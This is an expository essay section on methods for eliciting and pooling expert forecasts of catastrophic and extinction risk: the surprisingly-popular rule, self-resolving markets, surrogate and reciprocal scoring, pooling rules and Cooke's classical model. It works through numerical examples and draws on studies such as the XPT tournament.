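Prelec later used the same comparison to choose the best answer. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), written with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, recommends the answer whose actual share of the vote most exceeds its predicted share. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also know that many others will get it wrong.

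An example with invented numbers shows why the correct answer tends to be surprisingly popular. Suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% would if it were not. Anyone who isn't certain which is true predicts a share between 65% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 65%, which makes yes less popular than the average prediction and no more popular. The method therefore selects no, the minority answer, without the organizers having to know who the experts are.

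Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the market prices of artworks. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. All these questions had answers that someone already knew or could look up, and on most of them some respondents knew things that others didn't. Those conditions don't hold for the probability of extinction, which no minority of respondents already knows.

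The rule also assumes that respondents agree on how the votes would divide under each possible truth. Members of a risk-focused community may instead guess other people's opinions from their friends' opinions. Suppose 40% of a panel thinks the risk exceeds 1%. These worried members predict that 60% of the panel holds this view, and the others predict 35%. The average prediction is 45%, so the low estimate is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. If the worried members had correctly predicted 40%, the average prediction would have been 37% and the rule would have selected the high estimate, even though the evidence about the risk was the same.

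### Markets without outcomes and surrogate scores

Another approach is to pay people for predicting a better-informed forecaster. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which participants give their forecasts one after another. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability. If that is 5%, a market will have 20 reports on average. All but a few participants then receive a payment that depends on the final forecast. With *p* for a participant's forecast and *q* for the final one, the payment rises with

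*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

Her best report is the average value she expects *q* to take. That average is her own estimate if the last participant knows everything she knows and more, and both started from the same prior. If she expected further information to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already.

This argument fails when the participants have different priors. For example, a skeptic may put the probability at 0.1% and think the final forecast is equally likely to come from someone who agrees with her or from someone who will say 25%. She maximizes her expected payment by reporting about 12.6%, so the market again pays her for predicting who will take part.

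Surrogate scoring, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen proposed in 2020, uses other forecasters' answers to guess the outcome and then corrects for how often such guesses are wrong. If the guess is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, a forecaster receives

(0.8 × score if the guess is right − 0.2 × score if it is wrong) / 0.6,

which on average equals the score that the true outcome would have given. The error rate has to come from patterns of agreement across many similar questions. People who share a mistake agree with one another as consistently as people who are right, so their error rate will look low. Surrogate scoring could help when outcomes on many comparable questions are missing or late, but there is no set of comparable questions about human extinction.

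### Predicting others in the 2022 tournament

The XPT paid participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, so it also measured how accurately they did this, known as their intersubjective accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the most accurate participants on this measure gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources, including nuclear and biological risks as well as AI.

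Some readers treat this as a reason to trust the lower estimates. Their argument assumes that people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict events well, and that this skill extends to the end of the century. The first assumption has some support. Karger and colleagues (2022) describe the two kinds of accuracy as highly correlated, at least in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, on the XPT questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Someone who can predict the median can therefore predict a figure that is more accurate than a typical participant's forecast.

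The second part is much weaker. People who did well on the XPT's short-run questions did not give lower estimates of long-run risk, as they should have if predicting others identified the better forecasters and better forecasters saw less danger. Those questions were a weak test, but the pattern in intersubjective accuracy probably has another cause.

One possible cause is the scale used to measure errors. Suppose the panel's median is 1%, and everyone predicts a value halfway in log-odds between the median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.1% predicts about 0.3%, and someone who believes 10% predicts about 3.2%. Their errors are almost equal in log-odds, but in percentage points they are 0.7 and 2.2. Squaring the percentage-point errors makes the more worried person's penalty about eleven times as large, although both people understand their colleagues equally well. If FRI measured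 errors in percentage points, this alone could make people with low estimates look better at predicting others.

Differences between superforecasters and experts could also explain the pattern. Superforecasters gave lower estimates, made up most of those who finished, and had more practice with such tournaments. If they also predicted other participants better, the pattern across the whole panel may only reflect the gap between the two groups. FRI could test both explanations by measuring the errors in log-odds and calculating the correlation separately within each group. If the pattern remained, it would be more interesting, but it still wouldn't show that the lower estimates were closer to the truth.

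Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. This is also weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. Prelec's scheme depends on people reasonably expecting their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so sensible worried participants would overestimate other people's forecasts somewhat, and sensible skeptics would underestimate them somewhat. The overestimation would count against the worried participants' judgment only if their errors were clearly larger than the skeptics', again measured in log-odds.

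### A correct minority

Reciprocal scoring can penalize a forecaster for being more accurate than the group she is scored against. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-level Olympiad result that AI achieved in July 2025. If the prize had depended on the squared distance from their median, a participant who gave 60% in 2022 would have received a penalty of 0.33, while someone who repeated the median would have received none. Scored against the actual outcome, her Brier penalty would have been 0.16, compared with 0.95 for the person who repeated the median. On a question about extinction, nobody would ever find out that reciprocal scoring had rewarded the less accurate forecaster.

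Even scoring by outcomes can reward conformity if it compares forecasters with one another. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone who knows nothing about a question can improve their relative score by copying the community's average instead of skipping the question. A co-author who ranked among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus thought copying the median could bring a new user into the top 100 within months. An independent forecaster who is right will still eventually outscore the copiers on such a platform.

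To protect dissenters, organizers can pair each long-run question about the world with one about the other team's forecasts, as the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues recommends. The participant in the example could then record 60% as her own estimate and still earn a prize by predicting 2.3% for the superforecasters. Together, the two answers would show that she knew she was in a minority and disagreed anyway. But the prize would no longer give her a reason to think carefully about her own estimate, or to avoid saying what her colleagues want to hear.

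The composition of the panel determines which forecasts reciprocal scoring rewards. Suppose estimates in a risk-focused community center on 9% and those in the rest of its field on 1%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If community members make up a quarter of every team, the median that forecasters must predict is about 1.6%. If they make up half, it is 3.1%, and if they make up three quarters, it is 5.7%. A forecaster who says 3% can have the best score on one panel and a mediocre score on another. Larger prizes would bring everyone closer to the median but would not change whose opinions determined it. Reciprocal scoring therefore preserves the effect of who was selected for the panel, and it gives dissenters a financial reason to conform.

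Paying forecasters to predict a reference group's estimates could correct for selection only if that group were representative. Organizers could collect careful estimates from a random sample of a whole field, keep them secret, and pay members of the risk-focused community and a group of skeptics for accurately predicting the sample's median. Both camps would have to learn what the rest of the field believes and why. The organizers would still need to publish each camp's own estimates separately, because a good prediction of the field's opinion is not a better estimate of the risk.

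## Weighting experts by measured performance

At the end of the 2023 study of AI risk, the median estimate of existential catastrophe was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. If everyone on a panel held one of these two views, the panel's combined estimate would depend on how many people of each kind the organizers invited and how the analysts averaged the answers.

| Concerned members | Arithmetic mean | Average in log-odds | Median |
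|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| Half | 10% | 1.7% | Anything from 0.12% to 20% |
| Four in five | 16% | 7.9% | 20% |

The arithmetic mean barely depends on how skeptical the skeptics are. If they all lowered their estimates a thousandfold, the mean of an evenly split panel would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%. The average in log-odds would fall from 1.7% to about 0.05%, so anyone who gives a tiny number can greatly influence it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying estimates are, so a few wild answers barely move it. On a divided panel, however, one person can determine it. The median is 20% with 11 concerned members and 10 skeptics, but 0.12% with 10 concerned members and 11 skeptics.

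No pooling rule is neutral, because each suits a different account of why people disagree. If exactly one camp is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the camps' estimates. If everyone has read the same evidence with some random error, and the errors are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them, averaging log-odds makes more sense. Bayesian methods, which treat the experts' answers as data, aren't neutral either. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of such methods, notes that the result depends on the analyst's prior and on the assumed link between forecasts and outcomes.

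All three rules in the table count each expert equally, so a community that sends more people gets more influence. Performance weighting instead gives more weight to experts who do better on a test. Reputation is a poor basis for weights. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study in which weights based on scientific citations could produce unacceptably inaccurate combined estimates. They also cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance.

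### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed with colleagues in the 1980s. Experts answer the target questions, which no existing data can settle, and test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions or will learn them during the study. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable as test questions because experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores don't predict their performance in their own subject.

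For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three numbers, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The calibration score measures how well the true values fit these probabilities. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. If *N* is the number of test questions, *p* the stated probability of each interval and *s* the share of true values that fell into it, the analysts calculate

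2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The sum is the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the stated probabilities. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they diverge. For an expert whose probabilities are right and whose test questions are independent, the whole expression approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a result at least this bad by chance.

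Suppose Nora and Omar each answer 20 test questions. Nora's true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times into the four intervals, exactly as her probabilities imply, so her calibration score is 1. Omar's fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 times. Half of them lie outside ranges that should have missed only two in 20. His relative entropy is

0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.511.

Multiplying by 40 gives 20.4, and a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large only about 0.01% of the time. Omar's calibration score is therefore about 0.0001.

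An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analysts take the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. They then measure how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that range. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of 0, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15.

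An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Calibration affects the weight far more because it varies by several orders of magnitude within a typical panel, while information varies by a factor of about three. Even if Omar's information score were three times Nora's, he would get only about 0.04% of the weight.

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The weights need some cutoff to reward honest answers in the long run, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Analysts therefore try different values and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the test questions. The resulting forecast often depends on very few people. In a set of 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the weights gave a single expert all the weight in 13. The other experts in those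 studies didn't necessarily do badly, because adding a decent expert can dilute the forecast of a better one.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions on topics such as the commercial fish catch in 2006, before official figures came out. Seven had calibration scores below 0.001 and got no weight. The other two got weights of 65% and 35%. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. Both methods gave nearly the same median estimates of the damage, but the ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

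Experts often score poorly on calibration. Across the 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

The model combines whole probability distributions, which matters even when all experts have equal weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges, known as quantile averaging, gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the distributions instead keeps most of the probability in the experts' original ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies, forecasts from quantile averaging had calibration scores below 0.05.

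### Comparisons with equal weights

The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. They beat equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the model's own scoring formula and the same questions that had determined the weights. Reusing those questions tends to favor performance weights.

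In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. In a preliminary check of 14 studies, he left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine studies, but if the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win in at least nine about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

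Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised, but he has argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head causes the same error in the other direction, so the test always shifts weight away from the expert who better predicted the missing answer.

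Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using four-fifths of the test questions and checked them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a set of ten questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended the count to 42 of 49. On average, the combined score for performance weights was 1.63 times the score for equal weights.

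That figure overstates how general the advantage is. On the questions held back, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equally weighted ones. Their combined score was still higher because their ranges were much narrower. That trade may be acceptable to someone who needs a best estimate, but a disaster planner has reason to refuse it, because a range that is slightly too narrow is most likely to leave out the rare outcomes that planners worry about.

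The gain is also modest for single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one, apparently on the same questions that had set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty, since performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights (1.46/1.65).

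### What a short test can measure

Ten questions are a weak test of whether an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

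Luck affects the weights even among perfectly calibrated experts. Their calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one may get 0.9 and another 0.1. If their information scores were equal and both experts were above the cutoff, the model would give the first nine times the weight of the second.

Still, some experts really are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, even though a short test measures the difference imprecisely. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and recalculated everyone's scores. If performance were a matter of chance, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They didn't, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was at most about one in a million.

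The measurement is worse when the test questions depend on each other. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) considers questions that share a cause, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several countries. One unexpected recession can push every answer outside an expert's ranges, and the score counts these as separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth, the 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

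Tests for catastrophe forecasters would be especially prone to this problem. The four AI results in the XPT all depended on how fast language models improved, so an expert who misjudged that pace could have missed all four. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited benefit. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

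### Ice sheets, volcanoes and bioterror agents

Several applications of the classical model concern hazards that could cause a disaster. The table shows calibration scores on the full set of test questions. It also shows the ratio of the performance-weighted forecast's combined score to the equally weighted forecast's when Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions. A ratio below 1 means equal weights did better.

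| Subject | Experts | Test questions | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Ratio on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | 10 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Eruptions of Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei | 14 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Fissure eruptions in Iceland | 14 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Volcanic hazard on Tristan da Cunha | 18 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 2.57 |
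| Effects of bioterror agents at different doses | 12 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 2.01 |

Equal weights did slightly better in three of the five studies, while performance weights did much better in the other two. On Tristan da Cunha, one of the 18 experts was so well calibrated and informative that the best forecast used only that person's answers. In general, Colson and Cooke found that the advantage of performance weights depended most on how good the best expert was. The number of experts and test questions made little difference.

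The ice-sheet study by Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall shows how concentrating the weight on too few experts can be a problem. Under the version of the weights in the table, one of the ten experts apparently received all of it, since the combined scores are identical to that person's. The information score rose from 0.52 to 1.55, while calibration fell. Coastal planners need to know how bad the rise could be in an unlikely case, and one expert's ranges are a weak basis for that. According to Beard and colleagues, Bamber and Aspinall reported that the panel was "exceedingly uncertain" about the key question. Bamber and Aspinall also asked the experts for the same estimate two years later to see how stable their judgments were. Beard and colleagues warn against giving more weight to experts whose answers stay the same, because a changed answer may reflect new evidence as well as guesswork.

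Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the method to advise on a long eruption that began in 1995. Experts in such a setting can learn from events and return to similar questions, but in most studies they can't. Researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the first 45 studies and in none of the next 33. So even for sea levels and volcanoes, the evidence that performance weights improve estimates of the target quantities comes from other questions.

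### When weights can correct for selection

Performance weights can correct for estimator selection if the people whom selection brings in also do badly on the test. Suppose well-calibrated members of a field estimate a risk at 1%, while overconfident members give extreme answers, some very low and some very high. An organizer recruits from a risk-focused community and gets eight overconfident people at 20% and two well-calibrated people at 1%. With equal weights, the panel's mean is 16.2%. If the eight have calibration scores of 0.001 and the other two have 0.5, the weighted mean of the same panel is 1.3%, even if the eight have information scores twice as high.

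A recent experiment that used language models instead of human experts shows the same strength. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when the group included unreliable ones. The test questions used to set the weights identified the unreliable models because those questions required skills similar to those needed for the target questions.

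Weighting experts by performance can't remove a bias that they all share, because a weighted average always falls within the range of the individual estimates. If an organizer invites only experts whose estimates are 5% or higher, the weighted average will also be at least 5%, however well the test measures their performance.

The test may also measure a skill unrelated to judging catastrophes, in which case the weights are random with respect to the catastrophe estimates. In the evenly split panel, where half the members estimate 20% and half 0.12%, suppose one member gets all the weight for being good at forecasting oil prices. The result is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. Over many such panels the average would still be about 10%, so the weighting would leave the effect of recruitment in place and add a large random error to any single panel's result.

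The XPT found almost no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting participants by their accuracy so far would probably have barely changed the typical estimate.

Beard and colleagues doubt that the classical model suits existential risk, because nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events, and there is no obvious way to tell how well skill at short-term forecasts carries over. They rate weighted averages no higher than ordinary surveys on any of their criteria, and consider them harder to carry out. The problem of testing skill is greatest for very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 300 independent dangers a 1% chance, and none of them happens. This result would occur about 5% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%. So even 300 questions would only begin to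 distinguish the two probabilities, and the classical model typically uses ten to twenty.

Whoever chooses the test questions can determine which group gets more weight. In the XPT, the domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks and less accurate on green technology. A test made up of AI questions would have shifted weight toward the domain experts, who were more worried about extinction, while one made up of energy questions would have shifted it toward the superforecasters. Analysts could limit this effect by having both groups propose questions and drawing a random sample from the combined list, under rules fixed in advance.

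### No weighted estimate of extinction so far

In their 2020 review, Beard and colleagues listed no estimates of existential risk that used performance weights. A brief search for later examples also found no estimates of human extinction risk that used them.

Another problem with applying the standard model directly is that the tail of every expert's distribution would depend on who is on the panel. Suppose analysts ask for the death toll of the worst pandemic this century, and one expert's 95% quantile is 50 million. The model spreads her remaining 5% evenly between 50 million and the top of the range. If the highest estimate from anyone on the panel is 1 billion, the top is about 1.1 billion, and the model gives her a 2.9% chance of more than 500 million deaths. If the highest estimate is 200 million, the top is about 220 million, and the same answers give a chance of zero. A logarithmic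 scale would change these figures, but they would still depend on the other panelists. To avoid this, analysts would have to ask for the probability of catastrophe directly and use the test questions only to set the weights.

A first trial would be easiest in biology, where relevant numbers are published every year. Organizers could recruit microbiologists and biosecurity researchers with a wide range of views and ask each to estimate the probability of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. They could then have everyone forecast 20 or more quantities due for publication within months, such as reported laboratory infections, the size of current outbreaks and how long particular vaccines take to develop. Before calculating any weights, they should compare the catastrophe estimates of good and poor scorers within each camp. If the estimates differed less between camps among good scorers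 than among poor scorers, overconfidence would explain part of the dispute, and performance weights would be worth using. If test scores were unrelated to the catastrophe estimates, weighting by them would only add noise, and the organizers would do better to publish each camp's estimates separately.
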